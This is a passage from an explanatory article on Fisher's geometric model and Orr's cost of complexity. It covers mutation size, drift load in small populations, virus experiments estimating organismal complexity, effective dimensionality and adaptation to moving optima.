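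Complexity also changes the direction of successful mutations. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) found that they point towards the optimum when there are few traits, but approach a right angle to that direction as traits are added. In the example, the average forward movement of a fixed mutation corresponds to an angle of about 63° from the direct line to the optimum with ten traits and 79° with a hundred. Most of the change caused by even a successful mutation in a complex organism therefore does not bring it closer to the optimum.

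The losses in fixation and in gain do not depend on Fisher's effect, although *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* describes them as its consequences. If mutations are extremely short, almost half of them help whether the organism has ten traits or a hundred, so Fisher's effect disappears. Adaptation is still ten times slower with a hundred traits, because each forward movement is smaller by a factor of √10, which reduces both the chance of fixation and the gain by that factor.

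This case also shows why Orr concluded that the rate falls *at least* as fast as 1/n. For a given length r and distance z, M(x) cannot rise when n does, so ten times as many traits slow adaptation at least tenfold. The slowdown can be far greater. With steps of 0.2, going from 100 traits to 1,000 slows adaptation about 6,900-fold, because at 1,000 traits only one mutation in 1,300 helps, and most of those help very little. The minimum slowdown holds for each length separately, so it also holds for any mixture of lengths, provided that simple and complex organisms draw from the same mixture.

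### Three ways to compare simple and complex organisms

Orr's conclusion depends on giving both organisms mutations of the same total length. One could instead give each organism mutations of the length at which it adapts fastest, or keep the typical change in each trait the same. The table compares the results at z = 1. The last column shows the fitness that an organism already at the optimum would lose from a mutation of that length, with the figure for ten traits first.

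| What stays the same | r if n = 10 | r if n = 100 | Progress per million mutations, n = 10 | Progress per million mutations, n = 100 | Slowdown | Harm at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2,350 | 60 | 39-fold | 2% and 2% |
| Each has its best length | 0.59 | 0.19 | 6,080 | 61 | 100-fold | 16% and 1.7% |
| Change per trait, 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 340 | 60 | 5.6-fold | 0.2% and 2% |

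(The progress figures are the initial rate scaled up to a million mutations. No population would keep up that rate, because its distance to the optimum would shrink.)

The organism with a hundred traits adapts at practically the same speed in every row, because a mutation length of 0.2 happens to be close to the length at which it adapts fastest. The comparisons differ in the length of the simple organism's mutations. These are about nine times as long in the second row as in the third, and the simple organism's speed differs 18-fold between the two rows.

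Length matters so much because speed is proportional to r² as long as mutations are short. With a constant change of 0.02 per trait, the total length r is 0.02√n, so r² grows in proportion to n and exactly cancels the 1/n in Orr's formula. Adaptation then slows only because M(x) falls from 0.425 to 0.075. This 5.6-fold slowdown is smaller than Orr's minimum of tenfold, which does not apply when the total length changes with n.

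If mutations change each trait by a constant amount, the cost of complexity can be almost zero or extreme, depending on that amount and the number of traits. With a change of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the scaled mutation size x is very small for both organisms, and the complex one adapts only about 14% more slowly. But with a change of 0.02 and a thousand traits, the mutation's total length is 0.63 and x is 10. A helpful mutation must then move the organism ten times as far toward the optimum as a typical one, and adaptation practically stops. Longer mutations compensate for complexity only until their sideways movement cancels their benefit.

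The 100-fold figure for the best lengths is approximate because the formula assumes small gains. Helpful mutations of the best length give the ten-trait organism an average advantage of about 10%, which is large enough to make that assumption less accurate.

Orr specified a mutation's total length first and then chose a random direction, which he called building mutations from the top down. In *Orr HA 2000 Adaptation and the cost of complexity*, he contrasts this with a 1984 model by Rechenberg, who helped invent evolution strategies. Rechenberg built mutations from the bottom up, changing each trait independently. With many traits, this makes nearly all mutations about equally long. If a hundred traits each change by about 0.02, 95% of the mutations have lengths between 0.17 and 0.23, and very short ones almost never occur. Orr avoided this method because he considered it biologically unrealistic,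 since geneticists usually assume that small mutations are the most common.

His objection concerns the shape of the distribution, though. Lengths could follow an exponential distribution, with small mutations the most common, and still be longer on average in complex organisms. Whether they are has to be measured, and one possible check is how much harm mutations do. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes* notes that the change per trait has to shrink as 1/√n for mutations at the optimum to have the same average effect on fitness in simple and complex organisms. That amounts to Orr's assumption of equal total length. If mutations typically did ten times as much harm in an organism with ten times as many traits, a constant change per trait would describe them better. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, instead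 examined the traits of yeast, nematode and mouse mutants.

### Why the loss is steeper than in evolution strategies

When every organism has mutations of the best length for its current position, the scaled size x is the same for all of them. Substituting r = 2zx/√n into Orr's formula gives

dz/dt = −8x² M(x) z³/n²,

which at the best value of x is about −0.61z³/n². The speed falls as 1/n². The (1+1) evolution strategy searches the same sphere, but its best progress rate of 0.202z/n falls only as 1/n. A mathematical analysis described in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) likewise found that its rate of convergence is of order 1/n when there are many dimensions.

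The extra factor of n comes from drift. The best step length r shrinks as 1/√n, and the part of the step toward the optimum is smaller than r by another factor of √n, so the gain from a helpful step is proportional to 1/n for both the engineer and the population. The engineer keeps every improvement, but a population keeps one only with probability 2s. Because s is proportional to the gain, that probability also falls as 1/n.

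At distance 1 and with ten traits, the engineer's method gains 0.020 per trial, and the population gains 0.006 per mutation. With a hundred traits, the gains fall to 0.0020 and 0.00006. Even when each uses its own best step length, the population loses about 70% of the possible progress to drift with ten traits and 97% with a hundred.

The population also slows as it approaches the optimum, even if its mutations shrink to stay at the best length. For a hundred traits, the engineer needs about 340 trials each time to halve the distance, while the population needs about 25,000 mutations to go from distance 1 to 0.5 and almost 100,000 to go from 0.5 to 0.25. At half the distance, the best step gains half as much distance, and fitness is half as sensitive to each unit of distance, so helpful mutations have a quarter of the advantage and a quarter of the chance of becoming fixed.

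These figures count mutations rather than time. A large population tries many mutations in each generation, whereas an engineer with one wind tunnel must test designs one at a time, so the population may still need less time.

### The curve of fitness over time

Orr's formula also describes how fitness rises during a whole bout of adaptation. In a population far from the optimum, the rise speeds up at first, because a given relative improvement adds little when fitness is low. If mutations are extremely short, fitness rises fastest when it reaches 37% of its maximum. With mutations of length 0.2, it rises fastest at about 30% of the maximum with ten traits and 21% with a hundred. After that, the rise slows. In a population that starts above the point of fastest increase, the rise slows from the beginning.

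The final approach is very slow if the length of the mutations stays the same. The following figures again use r = 0.2.

| Distance to the optimum | Fitness | Mutations needed, n = 10 | Mutations needed, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 250 | 6,700 |
| From 1 to 0.5 | 0.61 to 0.88 | 390 | 45,000 |
| From 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 1,000 | 25 million |

The complex population takes 26 times as many mutations as the simple one over the first stretch and about 24,000 times as many over the last, so a slowdown measured at a single distance, such as the 39-fold figure at z = 1, can be a poor guide to the whole approach. The last stretch takes so long because a step of 0.2 is close to the best length for a hundred traits at distance 1 but about four times too long at distance 0.25. Tenaillon makes the general point that no length is best at every distance. In a population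 with mutations of many lengths, short mutations account for more of the progress as long ones become less likely to help, and the curve flattens less abruptly.

Simulations produce a similar curve without Orr's assumption that mutations spread one at a time. *Evolution of clonal populations approaching a fitness peak* simulated asexual populations in which many mutations, helpful and harmful, arose in every generation and competed. Fitness generally rose quickly and then levelled off, and populations with more traits adapted more slowly. Mutations accumulated in step with fitness and stopped accumulating once it had levelled off. They accumulated at a nearly constant rate only when most had practically no effect, and fitness then rose very slowly. Experimenters can therefore check how mutations accumulate as well as how fitness changes. A population whose fitness rises steeply while it accumulates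 mutations at a steady rate does not fit the classical model well.

### The best mutation size and an effective number of traits

The best scaled mutation size, x, is the same for every n. The speed of adaptation at a given distance from the optimum is proportional to x²M(x), which is greatest at x ≈ 0.93, where about 18% of mutations are beneficial. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* gives 0.95, but the speeds at the two values differ by only about 0.1%.

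The mutation size that gives the fastest adaptation is larger than x = 0.61, the size most likely to become fixed, because speed also depends on how far each fixed mutation moves the population. Larger mutations become fixed less often but bring more progress when they do.

Orr saw in this constant a way to define an *effective number of dimensions* for a species. If someone could find the mutation length r that brings the fastest progress at a known distance z, the formula for x would give

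n = (2 × 0.93 × z/r)² ≈ 3.4z²/r².

If mutations of length 0.3z worked best, for example, the organism would behave like one with 38 equal and independent traits. This effective number of traits resembles effective population size, and it would be useful because obvious substitutes for n, such as the number of genes, are unreliable. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* notes that the multicellular green alga *Volvox carteri* has the same number of genes as its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*.

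The method would be hard to carry out because it requires the total length of mutations over all traits, including traits nobody has measured, and the distance to an optimum whose position is usually unknown. The best length is also hard to pinpoint, because the speed stays within 10% of its maximum for x between 0.68 and 1.21. The estimate depends on the square of the length, so an experiment that could not distinguish speeds within 10% of each other could yield an estimate anywhere from about 60 to 185 for an organism with 100 traits. The 2021 notes reasonably treat the proposal as more of a thought experiment than a practical method, but the idea of summarizing an organism by the n it appears to have does not depend on this measurement.

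### Speed of approach and final fitness

Orr compared how fast organisms approach a given optimum, not how fit they can become. In the model, fitness at the optimum is 1 regardless of the number of traits. A real organism with more traits might reach resources or escape enemies in ways that a simpler one cannot. In *Adaptation and the cost of complexity* (2000), Orr allows that such ecological advantages may more than compensate for slow adaptation. He also says that the cost of complexity does not include what it takes to produce a more complex organism, such as the energy needed to build and maintain extra organs.

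The existence of complex organisms does not disprove Orr's prediction, because a lineage that adapts 39 times more slowly can still adapt well if its surroundings change slowly enough. The disadvantage matters most when the optimum changes again before the population has caught up, or when a simpler competitor faces the same change. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, called the prediction surprising, at least on a naive view, and said there was little evidence about whether such a cost applies in nature.

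The disadvantage also depends on where the two organisms start. The comparisons above place both at distance 1, so the typical trait of the complex organism begins closer to its best value. Suppose instead that an environmental change displaces every trait by the same amount. If this puts the organism with ten traits at distance 1, it puts the one with a hundred at distance √10, or about 3.2. With mutations of length 0.2, the scaled size is then the same for both organisms, so a mutation is equally likely to help either one. The logarithm of fitness also rises at the same initial rate in both. But the complex organism starts ten times as far below the maximum log fitness, so it still closes the gap at a tenth of the relative speed.

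## How hard complex organisms are to maintain in small populations

In Orr's calculation, drift never fixes harmful mutations, so even a very complex organism eventually reaches its optimum. In a real population, drift fixes some of them, so the population hovers at some distance from the optimum, and this distance is larger when there are more traits. The resulting shortfall in fitness is the population's *drift load*. Unlike slow adaptation, this cost of complexity remains however long the population has had to adapt.

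### Harmful fixations and the mutations that repair them

Selection cannot reliably remove a mutation whose disadvantage is smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. In a population of 15 individuals with one copy of each gene, a mutation with a 2% disadvantage is about three quarters as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. In a population of 1,250, the same mutation has practically no chance of fixation.

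In Fisher's model, each harmful fixation moves the population away from the optimum, which makes beneficial mutations more common. Many of these are *compensatory mutations*, which are beneficial only because of earlier damage. If drift has fixed a mutation that makes a finch's beak too long, a mutation that shortens the beak can compensate for it, whichever gene it occurs in. Far fewer mutations can reverse the original one, because a reverse mutation has to restore the original DNA sequence.

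The population settles where the average loss from harmful fixations equals the average gain from helpful ones. Hartl and Taubes (1996) pointed out that genes then keep acquiring favourable mutations without any permanent improvement in how they work. Someone who counted only the favourable mutations would think the population was still adapting.

*Compensating for the meltdown* (Whitlock, Griswold and Peters, 2003) reviews the evidence that such repairs happen. In Burch and Chao's experiment, the original mutation had cut the virus's fitness by about 90%. Control populations without that mutation gained no fitness over the same period, so the recovery was a response to the damage rather than general adaptation to the laboratory. In another experiment, three streptomycin-resistant strains of *E. coli* grew for 180 generations without the antibiotic. At the start, resistance reduced their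 fitness by 14% to 19%. By the end, the same resistance mutations gave an advantage of 3% to 25%, because other genes had changed.

Compensatory mutations matter for the survival of small populations. In models from the early 1990s that left out beneficial mutations, even populations in the thousands went extinct within a few thousand generations. Poon (2000), in *The evolution of the genetic load caused by recurrent mutation*, found that including compensatory mutations leads to qualitatively different conclusions about extinction risk. But this more optimistic result is partly built into the geometric model, which always allows a step back towards the optimum. Whitlock and colleagues note that some damage may be much harder to repair, for example in a metabolic process where more efficiency is always better. An earlier model by Whitlock, which allows for such damage, has a critical effective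 population size, probably in the low hundreds, below which fitness keeps falling.

### Three formulas for equilibrium fitness

Hartl and Taubes (1998) analysed many populations evolving separately towards the same optimum, with fitness falling as the square of the distance. At equilibrium, the average phenotype of all the populations is exactly the optimum, because their errors point in every direction and cancel. Each population is still off the mark, and average fitness is

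1 − (n + 1)/(8N).

Art Poon and Sarah Otto assumed in 2000 that fitness falls in a straight line with distance, and obtained approximately

2N/(2N + n).

With ten traits and N = 100, the drift load is 1.4% by the first formula and 4.8% by the second. For the bell-shaped fitness function, Whitlock and colleagues give a load of about n/(n + 4N), which is 2.4% in this example. The formulas give different loads, but in all of them the load is roughly proportional to n/N when it is small. By Poon and Otto's formula, a population with as many individuals as traits still has two thirds of the maximum fitness.

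A straight-line decline is hard to reconcile with experiments. A mutation that adds 0.1 to the distance would cost 10% of fitness at the optimum, half of it in an organism with a fitness of 0.2, and all of it in one with a fitness of 0.1. Olivier Tenaillon and three colleagues therefore used a more flexible function in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* (2007):

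w = exp(−z^Q),

where Q sets the curvature. Q = 1 gives a simple exponential decline, and Q = 2 gives a bell curve.

Their solution uses a method from *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005). At equilibrium, populations change from phenotype A to phenotype B as often as from B to A. If mutations in the two directions are equally common, only the chances of fixation matter, and their ratio is (w_B/w_A) raised to the power 2N − 2 for organisms with one copy of each gene. The time a population spends at a particular phenotype is therefore proportional to w²ᴺ⁻². With N = 15, a population spends only about 5% as much time at a phenotype whose fitness is 10% lower.

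Selection thus strongly favours each good phenotype over each bad one, but there are many more bad ones. The number of phenotypes at distance z grows as zⁿ⁻¹. Doubling the distance doubles that number with two traits and multiplies it by 512 with ten. Drift pushes the population outwards simply because most of the space is there. Weighing the two effects against each other gives an average fitness of

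F = (1 − 1/(2N − 1))^(n/Q).

Simulations with populations of 3, 10 and 100 individuals agreed with the formula. The table compares two values of n/Q.

| Effective population size N | Fitness if n/Q = 10 | Fitness if n/Q = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 1,250 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

The more complex organism loses almost no fitness in a large population, but in a population of 15 it loses nearly four fifths, while the simpler one loses less than a third. To keep 95% of maximum fitness, the simpler organism needs an effective population of about 100 and the more complex one about 440, so the required size is roughly proportional to n.

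### Why mutation size affects only the waiting time

The formula does not include the size of mutations. Even if large mutations are rarer than small ones, a step from A to B is as long as the step back, so the frequency of steps of that length cancels when the two flows balance. This works only if mutation has no preferred direction. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* adds a separate factor for the mutation process. A bias towards worse phenotypes would increase the load.

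The strength of selection also cancels out. In a zone near the optimum, differences in fitness are too small for selection to overcome drift. Stronger selection makes this zone narrower, but the fitness lost within it stays about the same. According to *Cryptic Variation between Species and the Basis of Hybrid Performance*, the loss is about 1/(4N) per independent trait in a variety of models, which agrees with the 2007 formula for the bell curve when N is large.

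Each trait contributes the same load however strongly selection acts on it, so the total load doesn't depend on selection being equally strong on all traits. Whitlock and colleagues simulated populations of ten individuals and drew the strength of selection on each trait at random. After 100,000 fixed mutations, the load was close to that in populations where selection was equally strong on all traits. The total load is also unchanged if each mutation affects only one group of traits, because the fitnesses of the separate groups multiply and their exponents add up to n/Q.

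All of these features do affect how long the population takes to reach equilibrium. A population of 1,000 with a hundred traits and the bell-shaped fitness function from Orr's calculation settles about 0.22 from the optimum, with a fitness of 0.975. It needs 25 million mutations to get from distance 0.5 to 0.25 with steps of 0.2, but only about 110,000 with steps of 0.05. The equilibrium is the same, but with the longer steps the environment might change before the population comes near it. Moura de Sousa and colleagues note that most theoretical work predicted the equilibrium but not how long a population takes to reach it.

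### Measuring the load in two viruses

If fitness at equilibrium depends on N and n/Q, an experimenter can keep populations at several sizes, wait for their fitness to level off, and estimate n/Q from the differences. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, ran such an experiment with ΦX174, a virus that infects *E. coli*. They grew the virus on a layer of bacteria, where each virus produces a visible clearing called a plaque, and started each new round from a fixed number of plaques, which ranged from 3 to 250 across populations. They used a chemical to raise the mutation rate to about 0.1 per genome per generation.

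To check that fitness was levelling off, they started some populations from a very fit virus and others from less fit ones. After 90 transfers, or about 450 generations, all six populations that began with high fitness and passed through only 3 or 10 plaques had declined. Of the four that began with lower fitness, one had risen, two had hardly changed and one had fallen slightly. The fittest of the populations kept at 100 plaques did not change significantly over another 275 generations at 250 plaques. Genome sequences showed little convergence, so different mutations had led to similar fitness, and contamination between populations could not explain the result.

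Silander and colleagues also measured 50 parents and 50 randomly chosen offspring in each of six populations. The estimated share of beneficial mutations was zero in the three fit populations and 16% in the three unfit ones. The average size of mutational effects did not differ significantly between the two groups. Fisher's model predicts that a larger share of mutations will be beneficial in populations farther from the optimum.

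Tenaillon and colleagues fitted their formula to 21 fitness measurements from these populations. For comparison, they used published results for vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV), from 24 populations that had passed through 2, 5 or 30 plaques at each transfer. Neither virus's maximum fitness was known, so they estimated it together with n/Q.

| Virus | Effective population sizes | Generations | n/Q (95% confidence interval) | Genes |
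|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΦX174 | 15 to 1,250 | about 450 | 45 (42–49) | 11 |
| VSV | 4 to 60 | about 40 | 10 (8–12) | 5 |

The estimated complexity of ΦX174 is more than four times that of the other virus, although its genome is only half as long. The ranking is plausible, because ΦX174 has more genes and depends on many more of its host's proteins to copy itself. Two viruses are too few to establish a pattern, though, and other methods of estimating n give much smaller numbers.

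The confidence intervals cover only the scatter in the data. Forty generations is a short time, and the evidence that VSV had reached equilibrium is that several populations showed no significant change. If populations start alike and are still diverging when measured, the difference between large and small ones is too small, and so is the estimate of n/Q. The length of the experiments could therefore explain part of the difference between the two viruses. The estimate is also nearly proportional to the assumed effective population size, which was the number of plaques multiplied by the generations between transfers.

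Tenaillon and colleagues estimated n by assuming that Q was about 1, because harmful mutations had similar effects in ΦX174 clones that differed 300-fold in fitness. This evidence seems to fit Q = 2 better. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* explains that harmful mutations act independently, on average, when fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum (Q = 2). With Q = 1, a typical mutation should do less harm far from the optimum. Changing Q to 2 would double the estimates of n to 90 and 20, without affecting the comparison between the viruses.

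### When genes disagree about the optimum

A population can also stay away from its optimum without any drift. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, gave Fisher's model two optima that differ in one trait. In a growing embryo, for example, the best growth rate may differ for genes inherited from the mother and those inherited from the father. Each new mutation is assigned at random to one of the two optima and spreads if it brings the phenotype closer to that optimum.

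The phenotype never settles, because each change that benefits one side creates opportunities for mutations that benefit the other. It also moves away from the optimum in traits for which both sides have the same optimum. The phenotype is always some distance from at least one side's optimum, so a mutation can bring enough benefit in the contested trait to spread despite doing damage in others. In the simulations, the average error per trait was about the same regardless of the number of traits, n. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total distance from the optimum then grows roughly as √n.

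The distance from the optimum caused by drift also grows as √n, but it shrinks in larger populations. Rautiala and Gardner assumed that every beneficial mutation spreads, so in their model a larger population does not reduce the harm from conflict. With two or more traits and equally matched sides, the phenotype was on average further from each optimum than the optima were from each other. Either side would have done better in the long run by accepting the other's optimum, though giving way would tend to make it worse off at the next step.

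These figures assume that all mutations are equally likely, including very large ones, which probably exaggerates the swings. The result also depends on pleiotropy. If each mutation changes only one trait, selection brings the traits without conflicting demands to their optimum and the extra loss of fitness disappears, but the drift load stays the same.

### Small populations that became more complex

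The formulas hold n fixed, but drift can also change how many traits an organism has. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, studied this with Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. A program copies itself faster if it can perform any of nine logical operations, each counted as a trait. The ancestor had 15 instructions and none of these traits. They evolved 100 populations at each of several sizes between 10 and 10,000 for 250,000 generations.

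The surviving populations of ten programs evolved a median of four traits. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 evolved a median of one, and those of intermediate size evolved none. In the smallest populations, drift had fixed slightly harmful insertions that lengthened the programs, and later mutations turned some of the added code into useful functions. The largest populations reached a similar length through rare, immediately beneficial insertions.

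Of the 100 populations of ten programs, 47 died out after their genomes had grown and accumulated harmful mutations. The median of four traits covers only the surviving populations. Longer programs also mutated more often. When LaBar and Adami held the mutation rate per genome constant, none of these small populations died out, but the median fell to two traits.

The advantage of small populations disappeared when deletions were nine times as common as insertions, and only the largest populations then had a median above zero. Many bacteria lose DNA more readily than they gain it, so drift may rarely build complexity in them this way. In other organisms, drift might build it in populations much larger than ten, because a typical insertion in these short programs was either lethal or reduced fitness by 10% to 90%, compared with 1% to 3% in *E. coli*.

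## Unequal directions, other fitness functions and moving optima

Orr assumed that all directions in trait space are alike, that fitness falls along a bell curve with distance from the optimum, and that the optimum stays in place. Work since 2003 has relaxed each of these assumptions. The cost of complexity remains after all three changes, though unequal directions can make it much smaller.

### Elliptical contours

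If selection acts more strongly on one trait than on another, the lines of equal fitness around the optimum are ellipses instead of circles. Suppose fitness is exp(−(4z₁² + z₂²)/2), so that selection is four times as strong on the first trait. One organism is 0.5 away from the optimum in the first trait, and another is 1 away in the second trait. Both have a fitness of 0.61, but a random mutation of length 0.4 helps the first organism 47% of the time and the second only 30%. The first organism lies on the flat side of the ellipse, where a step that goes partly sideways often lands inside. The second lies at the pointed end, where such a step usually lands outside.

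In 2005, Waxman and Welch used such contours to answer Haldane's objection to Fisher's picture of selection. They needed only one new quantity, which describes the phenotype before it adapts. In their model, the mutations that contribute to adaptation can be larger or smaller than in Fisher's.

The reason is easiest to see with many traits, none of which dominates. Let Sᵢ be the strength of selection on trait i and S̄ the average strength. Fisher's formula for the chance of improvement still holds if the distance z is replaced by

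D = √(Σ(Sᵢzᵢ)²) / S̄.

D is large when the organism's deviations from the optimum are in strongly selected traits and small when they are in weakly selected ones. Longer mutations are useful when D is large. For a given D, the chance of improvement falls with the number of traits exactly as before, so elliptical contours alone do not remove the cost of complexity.

### Effective dimensionality

Mutation can also be unequal, changing some traits more than others or tending to change two traits together. Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, allowed arbitrary interactions of both kinds and found that many interacting traits produce the same mutational effects as a much smaller number of independent ones.

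We can rescale the trait space so that selection is equally strong in every direction, and then choose axes along which mutational changes are independent. The variance of mutations along axis i is λᵢ. If the original traits were already independent, λᵢ is the variance of mutational changes in trait i multiplied by the strength of selection on it. A trait has a small λ if mutations hardly change it or if its value hardly affects fitness.

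At the optimum, a mutation lowers the logarithm of fitness by

½(λ₁y₁² + λ₂y₂² + … + λₙyₙ²),

where each y is an independent standard normal number. This damage has mean ½Σλ and variance ½Σλ². An organism with nₑ equal traits, each with the same value λₑ, would have mean damage ½nₑλₑ and variance ½nₑλₑ². The two organisms match if nₑλₑ = Σλ and nₑλₑ² = Σλ², which gives

nₑ = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

This is the *effective dimensionality*. Tenaillon writes it as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the λs divided by their mean. It equals n only if all the λs are the same.

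Suppose an organism has 100 traits, one with a λ of 10 and 99 with a λ of 0.1. The λs sum to 19.9 and their squares sum to 100.99, so nₑ is 19.9²/100.99, or about 3.9. By this measure, the organism behaves as if it had about four traits.

Martin and Lenormand also compared the effects of mutations across species, using gene number as a stand-in for complexity. Mutations tended to be more harmful and less variable in higher organisms, but the shape of the distribution differed little between *E. coli* and nematodes or fruit flies. They concluded that complexity may have a cost, but a much smaller one than earlier theory suggested.

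### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of traits matches only the mean and variance of the damage. With four equal traits, about one mutation in eight does less than 30% of the average damage. In the example with 100 unequal traits, almost none do, because small changes in the 99 minor traits always add up to about half the average damage.

*A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* identifies another exception. A single effective number usually works well for studying how mutations affect one trait, but it fails if selection acts mainly on a few other traits.

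The speed of adaptation also depends on the direction of the optimum. If mutations are very short, the logarithm of fitness rises at a rate proportional to the λ of the axis along which the population is displaced. The table gives approximate initial rates for populations at distance 1 in the rescaled space, with a typical total mutation length of 0.2.

| Traits | Direction of the error | Gain in log fitness per million mutations |
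|---|---|---|
| 100 unequal | Along the axis with the large λ | 14,000 |
| 4 equal | Any | 7,000 |
| 100 equal | Any | 60 |
| 100 unequal | Along one axis with a small λ | 30 |

The organism with unequal traits adapts about 500 times faster in its best direction than in a poor one. In the poor direction it adapts more slowly than an organism with 100 equal traits, because most of the length of its mutations lies along the one major trait, where any change is harmful.

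The effective number predicts speed well for a population recovering from a random harmful mutation. Such a mutation usually displaces the population along the axes with large λs, where later mutations can easily reverse it. A change in the environment may displace the population along other axes. If the displacement is in a random direction of the rescaled space, and mutations are very short, the average initial speed is the same as with 100 equal traits.

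Adaptation also slows once the population has corrected its error in the major trait, because errors in the minor traits remain. Tenaillon therefore recommends using a low effective complexity to study the effects of random mutations or short-term adaptation, and probably a higher one for long-term adaptation. The drift load also depends on all 100 traits. So unequal directions greatly reduce the cost of complexity for some kinds of adaptation but not for others.

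### Other fitness functions

A mutation is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum, so Fisher's result for the probability that a mutation is beneficial holds for any fitness function that always decreases with distance from the optimum. The speed of adaptation also depends on how much fitness increases when the organism moves a given distance closer.

Let k be the slope of the logarithm of fitness at the population's current distance from the optimum. A mutation that reduces the distance by a small amount g has an advantage of about kg, and Orr's equation becomes

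dz/dt = −(2r²/n) M(x) k per mutation.

For the bell curve, k equals z, which gives the original equation. For the exponential function e⁻ᶻ, k is always 1. For a straight-line decline, w = 1 − z/2, k is 1/(2 − z). None of these slopes depends on n, so the cost of complexity is the same for all three functions if the two organisms being compared have the same distance to the optimum and the same mutation length. The 39-fold slowdown in the earlier example with ten and a hundred traits applies to all three.

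The fitness function does affect how adaptation slows near the optimum. The next table shows how many mutations a population with a hundred traits needs if its mutations always have the best length for its current distance from the optimum.

| Distance to the optimum | Straight line | Exponential | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.5 | 22,000 | 16,000 | 25,000 |
| From 0.5 to 0.25 | 54,000 | 33,000 | 99,000 |
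| From 0.25 to 0.125 | 120,000 | 66,000 | 395,000 |

All three functions have the same slope at distance 1. Closer in, the bell curve flattens, so helpful mutations bring less advantage and drift removes more of them. The other two keep a noticeable slope up to a sharp point at the optimum. In every column, ten times as many traits would require a hundred times as many mutations. The cost of complexity would fall to the engineers' 1/n only if selection were so strong that nearly every helpful mutation spread.

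In 2003, Welch and Waxman modified Orr's model in ways that might have reduced or removed the cost of complexity, including letting each mutation affect only some traits. The changes reduced the cost to a limited extent, and Welch and Waxman judged Orr's result to be robust.

The curvature of the fitness function also determines how mutations combine. Suppose two mutations point at right angles to each other, and each lowers the log fitness of an organism at its optimum by 0.1. Together they lower it by 0.14 with the exponential function and by 0.2 with the bell curve. If log fitness fell with the fourth power of distance, they would lower it by 0.4. Researchers can learn about the curvature by comparing double mutants with single ones. According to Tenaillon, the combined effects measured in viruses, bacteria and yeast vary widely above and below the sum of the single effects but centre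 close to it, which favours the bell curve. If that is right, the steep slowdown in the last column is the most realistic of the three.

### An optimum that keeps moving

Orr's populations adapt to a single sudden change, but many environments change gradually. Sebastian Matuszewski, Joachim Hermisson and Michael Kopp analysed gradual change in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*. In their model, the population starts at the optimum, and the best value of one trait then changes at a constant speed while the best values of the others stay the same. Matuszewski and colleagues simulated adaptive walks, then checked the results with simulations of 1,000 individuals in which several mutations could spread at once.

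Organisms with more traits took larger steps towards the moving optimum, and the mutations they fixed had larger selective advantages. This seems opposite to Orr's result, but both occur because helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms. The optimum therefore moves further away before a helpful mutation arises. At that distance, mutations that would have overshot the optimum become helpful.

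Despite its larger steps, the complex organism lags further behind the optimum. As a rough illustration using Orr's formula, suppose that the optimum moves one unit of distance in the time it takes for 17,000 mutations to arise, and that every mutation has length 0.2. A population with ten traits settles about 0.23 from the optimum, with a fitness of 0.97. One with a hundred traits falls behind until it is about 1 from the optimum, where it adapts as fast as the optimum moves and has a fitness of 0.61.

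In simulations by Matuszewski and colleagues, populations with more traits went extinct sooner and tolerated only slower environmental change. The cost of complexity therefore remains when the optimum moves, and it can be more serious than after a sudden change because a population that falls too far behind the optimum dies out.

Some of the contrast with Orr comes from a different assumption about mutations. Matuszewski and colleagues kept the typical change per trait constant, whereas Orr kept the total length constant. They therefore ran further simulations of both assumptions, with a stationary optimum and with a slowly moving one. With a stationary optimum, the average step towards it grew with the number of traits under their assumption and shrank under Orr's. With a moving optimum, it grew under both. Under both assumptions, the advantages of the fixed mutations fell with more traits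 when the optimum was stationary and rose when it was moving.

Side effects also accumulate during the walk. The first step towards the optimum always disturbs the other traits, and some later steps mainly correct these disturbances. A few move the population backwards in the trait whose optimum is changing, because the correction increases fitness more than the backward movement reduces it.

The speed of the optimum also determines whether adaptation mainly reflects unequal selection or unequal mutation across directions. If the optimum moves slowly, the population stays close to it and only very short mutations help. These arise about equally often in every direction, even if long mutations do not, so the adaptive steps reflect the shape of the fitness peak. If the optimum moves fast, the population falls far behind and can use long mutations, so its steps reflect the directions in which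 mutation tends to move it. Traits that tend to mutate together can then pull the population to one side of the optimum's path, which researchers call the "flying-kite effect". Matuszewski and colleagues expect this effect to be strong mainly in populations close to extinction.

A moving optimum also makes steps of intermediate size the most common, whereas the smallest steps are the most common after a sudden change. Researchers who crossed marine and freshwater sticklebacks found a distribution that likewise peaked at intermediate sizes. They attributed the shortage of small effects to the difficulty of detecting them, which would fit adaptation to a stationary optimum. Matuszewski and colleagues point out that a moving optimum would explain the peak directly. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

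### Deriving the model from networks of traits

Fisher assumed independent traits and a round peak. Martin (2014), in *Fisher's Geometrical Model Emerges as a Property of Complex Integrated Phenotypic Networks*, derived both from a more general model inspired by networks such as metabolism. In his model, mutations alter many underlying traits, which together determine far fewer traits that selection keeps near an optimum. For example, the underlying traits might be enzyme levels that together determine a cell's growth rate.

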